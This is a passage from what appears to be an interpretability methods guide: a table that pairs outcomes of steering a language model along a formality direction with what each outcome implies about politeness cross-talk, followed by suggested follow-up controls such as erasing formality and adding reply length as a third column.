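| The original probe's reading changes, but the held-out probes and the ratings do not | The change is arithmetic |
| Random directions, or steps in both directions, raise formality as much | The effect is general disturbance |
| The mean difference raises formality, but the refitted direction does not | The mean difference probably worked through politeness |
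| Politeness rises along the mean difference but not along the refitted direction | Correlation in the sample caused the cross-talk |
| Politeness also rises along the refitted direction | The model may use formality to compute politeness, or both may share an unlabelled correlate |
| The interval for politeness extends beyond the limit | The test is undecided and needs more emails |
| Formality rises and the intervals for politeness stay within the limit in all four groups | The direction is clean with respect to politeness, for this readout and these steps |

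Erasing formality would then show whether the model's usual replies depend on it. The researcher could also add reply length as a third column, since formal emails may be longer and counting words requires no labels.
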